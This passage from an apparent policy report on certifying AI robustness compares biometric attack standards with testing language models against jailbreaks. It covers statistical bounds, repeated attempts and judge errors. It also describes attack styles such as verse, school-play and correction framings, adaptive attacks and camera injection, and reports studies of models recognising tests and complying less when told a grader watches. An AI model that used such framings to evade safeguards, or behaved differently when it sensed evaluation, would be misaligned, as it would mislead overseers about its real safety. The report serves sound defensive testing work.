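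Both rates must also come from the same settings. A face system accepts anyone who scores above a threshold, so a vendor could pass the attack test with a high threshold and the user test with a low one. FIDO requires a fixed threshold. For a chatbot, this means running both tests on the same model with the same filters and instructions.

The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard introduced a measure that adds the rate of accepted fakes to the rate of rejected users. In an invented example, a system that accepts 2% of fakes and rejects 20% of users scores 22%, while one that accepts 5% and rejects 4% scores 9%. The sum is useful for comparing products, but it treats the two errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A bank, for example, would probably rather reject a real customer than accept a fake. Separate limits on the two errors, like FIDO's, seem better for certification.

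An average can also hide high rejection rates among some groups of genuine users. FIDO offers an optional test in which the rejection rate must stay below 6% for each of three age groups, two gender groups and three groups of skin tones. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a limit on wrong refusals for each dialect or writing style. It's a pity that FIDO made this test optional, because a system that rejects older people much more often than others could still pass on its overall rate.

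### Video that never passes through the camera

All these rates concern fakes shown to a sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a picture or video directly into the system. On a computer, the attacker can install a virtual webcam that plays a deepfake, and an identity-checking website may treat it as an ordinary camera. This is harder on a phone, because the attacker may have to modify the operating system or intercept the app's calls to the camera.

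The ISO/IEC 30107 series describes nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, but its tests cover only the sensor. A system could therefore reject all 2,100 fakes in a laboratory's test and still accept an injected video.

Better detection of fakes shown to the camera may have encouraged injection attacks. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the laboratory director Kévin Carta explains that good systems easily recognise a video shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* says many identity-checking companies have reported a rise in such attacks. By 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, injection was the industry's main fear, while detection of presented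 fakes was "fairly mature". Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell testing or protection, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the explanation makes sense.

Germany's BSI and the European Association for Biometrics were examining injection attacks in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, but CEN did not publish a specification, CEN/TS 18099, until November 2024. No national or international standard on the subject existed before then, according to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). The specification is provisional and initially valid for three years, and CEN planned to ask its members after two years whether it could become a full European standard. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in development in July 2026.

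In ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), an early draft of that international version, the evaluator combines ways of getting data into the system with kinds of injected data, such as deepfakes made with a particular program. An attack that succeeds once reveals a vulnerability, and a second success shows that an attacker can exploit it. The evaluator then scores the effort the attack requires, much as in the Common Criteria, and disregards the attack if it requires more effort than the level under test. Under FIDO's percentage limits, by contrast, a product can pass after accepting ten fakes of the same kind. The draft's stricter rule suits injection, because an attacker who has a working method can automate it.

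The draft also requires tests with genuine users, and suggests that a product that rejects more than 15% of them might not get a positive result. iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, reports that its product rejected 1.3% of genuine users in an evaluation under CEN/TS 18099, and gives the specification's limit as 15%. That limit is lenient, because a product could reject one genuine user in seven and still meet it.

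Certification programmes have only partly adopted these tests. FIDO's January 2025 rules for remote face checks, where injection is a particular concern, require the vendor to document its protections and the laboratory to verify the documents. The laboratory doesn't have to try an injection attack, although FIDO says future versions may include penetration testing. In the United States, the latest federal guidelines on digital identity added requirements for detecting injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that a certification programme has since added matching criteria.

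### Kinds of fake that nobody tested

A laboratory can test only a tiny share of the possible kinds of fake, even among those shown to a sensor. A material's thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture can all affect whether a fake finger works. ISO/IEC points out that tens of thousands of kinds are easy to define from current materials alone. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not apply to a new material.

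Programmes can add new kinds of attack once they are known. In August 2023, for example, FIDO added deepfake videos shown on a screen. Until then, a product's worst reported rate did not have to cover them.

The worst rate can mislead in the same way for language models. Claude Haiku 4.5's worst rate across plain requests and verse was 2.27%. Its rate on the later study's rewrites was 25.5%, though the judges and tasks also differed.

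The ISO/IEC draft on injection partly addresses this problem. At its two higher levels, the evaluator must use at least 10 or 15 kinds of injected data, including some that the product's security target does not list. The developer can't prepare only for the listed kinds, as a vendor can with FIDO's recipes. A few unlisted kinds can't represent every future attack, but they give some evidence of how the product handles attacks its developer did not expect.

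## What a pass on a finite test can show

If a laboratory tries several hundred attacks on a product and all of them fail, a short calculation shows how strong that evidence of robustness is. But the calculation rests on assumptions that often don't hold in tests of language models, and the resulting error usually makes the product look safer than it is.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer with probability p each time a laboratory sends it a harmful request, and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no unsafe answer in n trials is

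(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so the laboratory can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest rate that the laboratory cannot rule out:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in what statisticians call the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

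So 300 clean trials support the claim "at most 1%" (the exact minimum is 299), and "at most 0.1%" takes about 3,000.

The 95% describes the test rather than the chatbot. It means a chatbot with a true rate above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the provider takes the test five times with fresh requests and submits only the best result, that chance can reach 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

A rule of no failures is also hard on good products. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the claim requires, would still fail the 299-trial test about one time in four. A laboratory can avoid this by allowing a few failures in a larger test:

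| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support "at most 1%" | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least 299 items, enough to detect a failure rate of 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, however, a suite of 520 requests shows no failures 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the largest suite has 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about common failures but close to useless for rare, catastrophic ones, which seems right.

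The trials also have to be independent, and test requests often come in batches from the same template. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of requests per template and ρ measures how alike the answers within a batch are. Suppose a laboratory makes 300 requests from 12 templates, 25 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the 300 requests are worth about 88 independent ones and support only "at most 3.4%". Kaur treats this as an approximation. Requests that one language model has rewritten in one style probably resemble each other too.

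Most importantly, the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test, so a bound from a test on plain prose doesn't apply to verse. Kaur compared two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 requests from real users and found that benchmark requests resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the users' requests. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, since most users aren't attackers. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

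### What repeated attempts do to the risk

A user who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The attacker therefore needs about as many attempts to exploit this weakness as the 300 trials a laboratory needs to detect it.

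In practice, some harmful requests are much more likely than others to get an unsafe answer. Imagine two chatbots that both fail on 1% of single attempts. The first has a 1% chance of answering unsafely on each attempt, whatever the request. The second always answers one request in a hundred unsafely and never fails on the rest. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish them. After a hundred attempts at each request, the first chatbot has answered about 63% of the requests unsafely, and the second still only 1%.

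Measured systems fall between these two cases. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for several hardened versions of the model Llama 2 7B under an attack that resends a request with random changes, such as shuffled letters. Against one version, the attack succeeded on 17.3% of requests within 1,200 attempts. If every request had been equally vulnerable, 7,200 attempts would have raised this to about 68%, but the measured rate was 22.0%.

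Some researchers therefore measure how vulnerability varies between requests and then predict the effect of more attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make n attempts at each request and fit a curve, the beta distribution, to the success rates. If A(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, their prediction for a larger number N is

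A(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − A(n)] × (n / N)^α

The number α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests almost never succeed. Suppose 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4 (invented numbers). The predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or 76%. Treating all requests as equally vulnerable would give over 99%.

In the paper's experiments, 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points (another passage of the paper gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore be wrong for a persistent attacker. The prediction holds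 only for the attack, model, judge and kind of request used to make it.

A provider can make long runs of attempts harder by blocking users who keep trying, but attackers can practise on other models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 attack prompts on 20 models that anyone can download. The more strongly an attack worked on one model, and the more similar a second model was internally, the more likely the attack was to work on both. An attacker who practises on a similar model may therefore need only a few attempts at the real target.

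### Leaked questions and familiar attacks

Public test items end up on web pages that are then used as training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the multiple-choice question it was given, then wrote out further questions from the same test, in their original order and with the correct answers. It also reproduced the worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems.

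These were tests of ability, so they don't show that safety tests have leaked. But a model trained on the items in a safety test could learn to refuse those items and little else. Searching the training data for exact copies helps only partly. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions of the questions and synthetic data made from them can remain after the originals are removed.

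A developer can also prepare for a public test by training against well-known attacks, without having seen the test's items. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten input filters on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, and 145 were new, many of them framed as research or business tasks. The filter with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. For another filter, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points.

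Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the training data, but the study has no direct evidence of this. The new prompts may have been harder, and there were only 145 of them. The comparison is also uneven, because around 40% of the public prompts were harmless ones that a filter only had to let through, while nearly all the new ones were harmful. But this explains only a little of the gap. Even if Qwen3Guard-8B got every harmless prompt right, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful public prompts, compared with roughly a third of the new ones.

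Whether leakage, tuning or difficulty caused the drop hardly matters for certification, because a customer who read "91%" on a certificate would have expected far more protection against new attacks than the filter gave.

### One answer, under one setting

A language model's answers to the same request vary, but many tests record only one. One answer per request is often enough to estimate an average. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and using three answers raised this to 95%.

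It is not good enough for a user who keeps asking. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, with no disguise or trick. They compared the model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones for each request:

| Model | Requests with an unsafe answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
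|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is less certain, because a judge model labelled the answers and 10,000 tries give it 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have an unsafe answer even if none did. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) avoids this problem in a smaller experiment. A model gave 100 answers to each of 50 requests, and manual inspection found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. So repetition does work without any special attack, though the rates in the table may be too high.

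The system prompt, which is the set of instructions a provider adds to each request, also matters. These might be to sound cheerful or to act as a tax adviser. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared three kinds of attack against seven models in their default state. They then sent the same attacks to those models under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait.

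In the most extreme case, describing the model as conscientious raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. But one of the personalities lowered an attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% by default to 2%. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without an attack, every model refused under every system prompt, so a test of plain requests would not have revealed these differences.

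Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality did worse than the default. But 17 or 18 such cases would be expected even if the six settings differed only by chance, because the default would then be the worst about one time in six. The size of the largest changes is better evidence than this count. The models are also old and small. A current product might be more stable, but a provider would have to test it under its own instructions to know.

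### Judges that disagree

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common automated judging methods with human labels on two sets of answers, of 400 and 330. The best method agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the acceptable answers, respectively. On the second set, more than a third of the successes reported by the weakest method were not successes according to the human labels.

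The teams behind two of the judging methods had each made one of the sets, which might favour their own methods. However, the best method came first on both sets.

Such errors matter most when the limit is low. Let s be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a grader marks 5.8% of safe answers as unsafe, a chatbot that never gives an unsafe answer gets a measured rate of 5.8% and fails a 1% limit. A laboratory that also knows what share of unsafe answers the grader catches can calculate the true rate. For example, if the grader catches 90% and the measured rate is 10%, the true rate is (10 − 5.8) / (90 − 5.8), or about 5%. But the share of safe answers marked unsafe depends on the answers, and is probably lower for a model that mostly gives flat refusals.

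A person can remove false alarms by reading the answers the judge flags, which takes little time when there are few. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the thousands of answers nobody reads. They also weaken a clean result by raising the upper bound on the failure rate to 3 / (s × n), where s is the share of failures the judge catches and n is the number of trials. At the MLCommons judge's miss rate of 17.1%, 300 trials without a flag would support an upper bound of 1.2% instead of 1%.

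### Models that recognise a test

A language model may learn from its training data to recognise a test, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program a car to do so. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 downloadable models to tell records of test conversations from records of real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people had scored 0.819.

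A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. To check whether this happens, the researchers sent 35 models 200 harmful requests, both in their original form and with various sentences added. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but with 13.2% when the added text mentioned that a grader would assess the response. A laboratory whose prompts look like an exam could therefore understate the failure rate by about a quarter.

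The best objection to that reading comes from the same experiment, where compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the added sentence described the situation as real. If models behaved well only when they thought they were being tested, that sentence should have raised compliance. Perhaps both sentences just make a model more careful. Nayan and colleagues call benchmark scores optimistic because models detect tests, but their results are stronger evidence that models react to framing of any kind. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may recognise tests more often.

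### When the attacker adapts

All of this applies to fixed tests, whose requests don't depend on the system's responses. In adaptive testing, the examiner uses each response to revise the next attempt. Results from fixed attacks have held up poorly under adaptive testing.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used automated search and a competition with more than 500 people, and chose the attack that looked most promising against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

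This doesn't show that every product is that easy to break. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, rather than how much effort it would take to defeat. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a company may combine several. An effort rating of the kind used for bank cards would show how hard a defence is to defeat. Still, a provider that had certified one of these defences on the original evidence would have been badly wrong.

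*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later reported a similar result for prompt injection. Some defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. The paper tested adaptive attacks only on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, which probably exaggerates the difference.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups, changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A program outside the model, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging, but the program had specific secrets to look for. A filter for harmful advice has to recognise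 something much vaguer, and may need a language model to do it.

The rule of three doesn't apply to those 15,000 attacks because each one built on the ones before it, so the upper bound of 0.02% it would give is invalid. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. A second trial needs different people or a different starting point.

One campaign can still be good evidence if the examiners are good at telling weak systems from strong ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a strong system as against a weak one (90% versus 10%), and two separate failures are 81 times as likely. If the team instead breaks 85% of strong systems, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely against a strong one. A laboratory has to try its methods on systems whose weaknesses it already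 knows to estimate these rates. Kaur says that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them.

### What a mathematical proof covers

A test checks a few inputs from a range, while a proof can cover every input in it. The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international documents on neural network robustness includes a 2023 part on formal methods, which can provide such proofs.

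A toy version of the X-ray program shows how a proof works. Suppose it takes the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and reports pneumonia if the score 2a − b is above 0.5. An image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 scores 0.9. If each brightness can rise or fall by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. This is still above 0.5, so none of the infinitely many changes within that range can alter the result. If each brightness can vary by up to 0.15, the lowest score is 0.45, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

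For a real network, a prover can carry such ranges through every layer. In symbols, it tries to show that

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x whose distance from x₀ is at most ε

where x₀ is the original image, f(x) is the program's verdict and ε is the permitted change. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so this method can fail to find a proof even when the verdict is stable.

A successful proof covers every change within its range, which no number of trials can do. But it applies to one network, one image and one kind of change. It shows that the verdict stays the same, but the verdict may still be wrong. A proof about small changes in brightness also doesn't guarantee that the verdict will stay the same with a new scanner that alters the whole image.

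A similar guarantee is possible for text if someone lists the permitted changes. A provider might list five interchangeable options for each of 20 words in a job application. That makes 5²⁰ versions of the application, about 95 trillion, and a prover could in principle show that the ranking program gives all of them nearly the same score. This would be a valuable guarantee for ordinary variation in vocabulary.

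A proof that covers word substitutions would not cover the same letter rewritten in legal prose, because the order and length of the sentences change too. Covering such rewrites would require an exact description of every text that means the same thing, and nobody has one. A description that is too narrow leaves out verse, while one that is too broad includes letters that make different claims about the applicant and should get different scores. For a chatbot, the proof would also need an exact definition of an unsafe answer. If a judge model supplied that definition, the proof would guarantee only that the judge model never flags an answer as unsafe.

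### What a statistical certificate covers

A statistical certificate gives up certainty and needs no formula for meaning. It states, with a chosen level of confidence, that

the probability of an unsafe answer, for a request drawn from D, is at most 1%

Here D is a procedure for producing requests. For example, it could pick a harmful request at random from a large hidden list, pick one of ten styles with equal probability, have a named language model rewrite the request in that style, and send the rewritten request to the finished product. If 300 independent draws produce no unsafe answers, the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

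The usual calculation has limits even when its assumptions hold. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a sample contains no harmful answers, the lower bound is zero, so the result can't distinguish a rare danger from none. The bounds may also be wrong, with a probability the tester chooses in advance.

Better sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often rare failures occur. Angell, Singhal and their co-workers make an altered copy of the model that gives unsafe answers more readily, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy. In their tests, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. However, the method requires access to the inside of the model, which the provider of a ranking program doesn't have if it rents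 its model from another company.

They also used estimates for 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the set at random, so both parts came from the same rewriting model and would usually contain versions of the same requests. The experiment shows that the method can predict risk for requests similar to those already tested, which is all that a certificate over D guarantees.

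The 1% is also an average over D. If D consisted of a hundred equally likely styles, the product could fail every time in one of them and still meet the limit. Worst-family reporting addresses this problem in biometric tests. Requiring 300 clean trials in each of ten styles would take 3,000 requests, and the certificate still would not cover an eleventh style.

Adding more styles to D doesn't remove this problem, because an attacker doesn't draw from D and can keep using a wording that D almost never produces. That wording doesn't have to be unusual. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get past safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer the original wording harmfully about once in a million tries. For the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer, which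 asked the same thing in eight words, they estimated 19%.

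## Testing requirements that a benchmark score alone could not meet

No finite test can show that a system will resist an attack wording that nobody has tried, but a standard can leave fewer attacks untested and make it harder for the provider to predict which ones. The model clause below combines published proposals for AI testing with methods from emissions, security and biometric tests.

Suppose a company sells a hiring assistant that interviews job applicants by chat and scores their answers. Like the program that ranks job applications, it is a high-risk system that its provider can assess under internal control. Applicants may ask about the job or request extra time because of a disability. The assistant must refuse forbidden requests, such as a request to reveal another applicant's answers or raise a score.

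### The nine parts

The numbers in the table are examples, and a standard would have to set the actual values. In the last column, "published" means somebody has proposed the idea for AI, "synthesis" means it comes from combining other methods, and "mixed" means some of each.

| Part | The provider supplies | The examiner | The system fails if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | A written claim naming uses, languages, attacker effort and tolerated failure rates | Compares it with the sales material and with a minimum in the standard | The claim omits an advertised use or language, or falls below the minimum | Mixed |
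| 2. Public benchmarks | Scores and settings | Repeats a sample | More than 2% of answers are unsafe (a good score earns nothing) | Synthesis |
| 3. Paired requests | Access to the finished system | Sends 400 forbidden requests in plain prose and in four known styles, and reports each gap | Any version breaks the worst-family limit | Published |
| 4. Held-out variations | Digital fingerprints of the fixed system | Only then writes the restyled requests, adding three attack families absent from public sets | Any new family breaks the worst-family limit, or the provider has changed the system | Mixed |
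| 5. Worst-family limit | The tolerated rate from the claim, at most 5% | Calculates an upper 95% confidence bound for each family | The highest bound is above the tolerated rate (at 5%, more than 12 unsafe answers in 400) | Synthesis |
| 6. Adaptive testing | An account, and any documents the claimed attacker would have | Has two people attack the system for five days each | A method within the claimed effort breaks the worst-family limit on 400 fresh requests | Mixed |
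| 7. Harmless requests | The same system with the same settings | Sends 400 harmless requests in each style | The system refuses more than 12 of the 400 in any style | Mixed |
| 8. Deployed configuration | A record of the model, instructions, filters and settings | Repeats the worst family through an ordinary customer account | The record does not match, or the worst-family limit is broken | Mixed |
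| 9. Retesting | Notice of changes and of reported attacks | Repeats the plain set and the three worst families, or the whole test if the model is new | The system breaks any limit, or the provider hides a change | Mixed |

### The claim and the benchmark

The European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to match the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The draft cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, has a heading for assumptions about what the attacker knows. The tolerated failure rates follow those of the biometric programmes.

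A claim has to state which languages it covers because results in one may not hold in another. Bisconti and colleagues wrote their handmade poems in English and Italian but converted the benchmark requests to verse only in English, so their main result does not cover German. The subject of the request matters too, since verse raised the attack success rate by 45 percentage points for privacy requests and by 25 for sexual content. A hiring assistant holds personal data, so an average over all subjects could understate its risk.

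Providers write their own robustness claims, so a provider could write one that covers almost no attackers. The standard would therefore need to set a minimum, such as withstanding every attack that a person without special skills can prepare in a day.

Assessors can use the benchmark to reject bad systems early with little effort. Galisai and colleagues argue that benchmarks of direct requests probably understate risk when used without other tests. The rule that a good score does not count toward conformity goes further than their proposal.

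The code of practice gives benchmarks more weight. A provider normally needs independent external evaluators, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists an exception for models already proven comparably safe. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that comparison is based partly on benchmark performance. These benchmarks may measure ability rather than refusals, but a score can still help a model avoid the more demanding external evaluation.

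### Requests the provider has not seen

Galisai and colleagues built their benchmark on a simple rule: keep the harmful goal and its hazard category, and change only the form. Each restyled request then has a plain twin, and the gap for a style is

gap = (b − c) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b counts the requests that get an unsafe answer only in the new style, and c counts those that get one only in plain prose. Requests that fail both ways cancel out, so a hard subject doesn't inflate the gap.

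Because their rewrites also added an analysis task, the clause should give the plain twin the same task.

The worst-family limit determines whether a system passes, but the gaps help explain the result. If the gaps are near zero for known styles and large for new ones, the provider probably trained the system on the known styles.

The examiner shouldn't take all the new families from research papers, because a provider could read the same papers and prepare for them. For example, Bisconti and colleagues announced that they would try narrative, archaic, bureaucratic and surrealist forms, and several of these appeared in the later benchmark.

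A system has to pass on all eight versions of the requests (one plain, four in known styles and three in new ones), so testing more versions does not give a bad system more chances to pass. If its true failure rate is above 5% on even one version, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that version, however well it does on the others.

Some good systems will fail a test this strict. A system with a true rate of 2% in every family passes in all eight families only about 60% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% almost always passes. These figures assume independent requests and correct judging. People should therefore read the flagged answers, and the laboratory should correct the bound for failures that its automated judge misses.

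In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The draft could provide a common way to calculate the bounds.

### Searching beyond the list

Adaptive testing has the most published support. A safety framework by METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, includes open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a heading for red-team testing, in which people try to break the system.

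Defining failure is harder, because a skilled person can nearly always get one bad answer out of a chatbot. Under the model clause, any method the team finds within the claimed effort becomes another attack family, subject to the same limit. The examiner tests the method on 400 new requests, because results on the requests used to find it would overstate its effectiveness. The report also states the time, computing budget and number of messages used. An examiner who finds nothing must use the whole budget.

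Measuring wrong refusals is established practice, and the separate limit for each style follows the biometric tests.

CEN-CENELEC usefully defines the deployed configuration as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence the model's behaviour. The Joint Research Centre also wants standards to set security objectives mainly for the whole system. Testing through an ordinary customer account comes from the medical device cases.

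A provider that rents its model from a supplier may not know when the model changes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) retains the requirement that the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement could require the supplier to give notice before any change to the model.

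METR's framework sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations, and the draft cybersecurity standard has a heading for life cycle triggers. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A newly published attack does not change the product, so a retesting clause has to list it as a separate reason to retest.

### Two hiring assistants

Two invented hiring assistants, Alder and Birch, both claim to withstand attacks that an unskilled person can prepare in a day, with at most 5% unsafe answers in any family. The first nine rows count unsafe answers, and the last counts refusals of harmless requests:

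| Test | Alder | Birch | Most allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, 1,200 requests | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Plain prose, 400 requests | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Verse, 400 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Bureaucratic language, 400 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Legal prose, 400 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Dialect, 400 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| New family: minutes of a meeting, 400 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| New family: crossword clues, 400 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| New family: a school play, 400 | 61 | 7 | 12 |
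| Harmless requests refused, worst style, 400 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Alder does slightly better on the public benchmark, with 0.8% unsafe answers compared with 1.2% for Birch, and both pass easily. Alder also passes in all four known styles, with gaps of one percentage point or less.

Alder then fails on two of the three new families. When the request is part of a school play, it answers 61 of 400 unsafely (15.3%, with an upper bound of 18.5%). Of these 61 requests, 59 got a safe answer in plain prose, and one other request failed only in plain prose. The gap between the two versions is therefore (59 − 1) / 400, or 14.5 points. Alder's average unsafe rate across all eight versions is only 3.5%, so it would have passed a 5% limit on the average.

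The laboratory can stop there and give Alder's provider the failed requests. Training on school plays will not be enough to pass the next test, which will use other new families.

Birch does worst on the crossword clue family, giving 9 unsafe answers for an upper bound of 3.9%, so Birch goes on to adaptive testing. On the fourth day, a tester finds that Birch sometimes complies with a forbidden request that looks like a correction to an earlier draft. This method succeeds on 11 of 400 fresh requests, for an upper bound of 4.5%. Birch passes, but would have failed with two more unsafe answers. The examiner repeats the crossword clues through a customer account, gets 8 unsafe answers, and finds that the configuration matches the record.

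Four months later, Birch's supplier replaces the underlying model. The new version gives 26 unsafe answers to the crossword clues, so Birch's provider can continue to make the claim only if it keeps the old model or fixes the new one.

### The cost for a small company

The clause requires about 8,400 answers per product, including the benchmark and one extra family from the adaptive test. The computing should be affordable, and most of the cost is labour. Adaptive testing takes ten working days, and checking rewrites and answers might take another ten. At an assumed €1,000 a day, the twenty days would cost €20,000. This is far less work than the three person-months for a new smart-card chip, but the cost would be noticeable for a company with five employees, especially if it changes its model twice a year.

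Sending fewer requests would save little and make the test much less fair. With 59 requests per family, a system could show a failure rate below 5% only by making no mistakes. A good system, with a true rate of 1%, would then have less than a 1% chance of passing all eight versions.

It would be better to share the work. A model supplier could pay for one thorough search, and its customers could reuse the results and test their own finished systems with a smaller budget for adaptive attacks. But a weakness that one laboratory misses could carry over into every product built on the model, as happened with the flawed security chips.

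The Act also lets small companies simplify their technical documentation and parts of their quality management. But every provider must still meet the Act's required rigour and level of protection, so these simplifications are a weak argument for an easier attack test for small companies.

### Legal certainty with secret items

The clause keeps only the wording of the requests and the choice of new families secret. The standard would publish the limits, the number of requests, the maximum attacker effort and the checks on request quality. This should address a provider's reasonable objection that it can't comply with a test it is not allowed to see. Carmakers similarly know the permitted ranges for the on-road test but not the exact trip. A provider that fails should receive the requests it failed and be able to challenge them before a second laboratory.

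Testing on the new families is harder to justify, because Alder's provider can say that nobody warned it about school plays. But EU law already expects some providers to anticipate attacks that no list contains. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can cover a system meant for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. A recital says that adequacy depends partly on foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and rewriting a request as a play involves no technical modification.

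That ban concerns one especially serious harm and sets no numerical limit, so it doesn't settle what Article 15 requires. But it weakens the claim that a legal duty must list every attack in advance.

The secret test questions should also stay outside the standard. Otherwise someone could use the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access to standards to demand them.

### Repeatability, leaks and changed meanings

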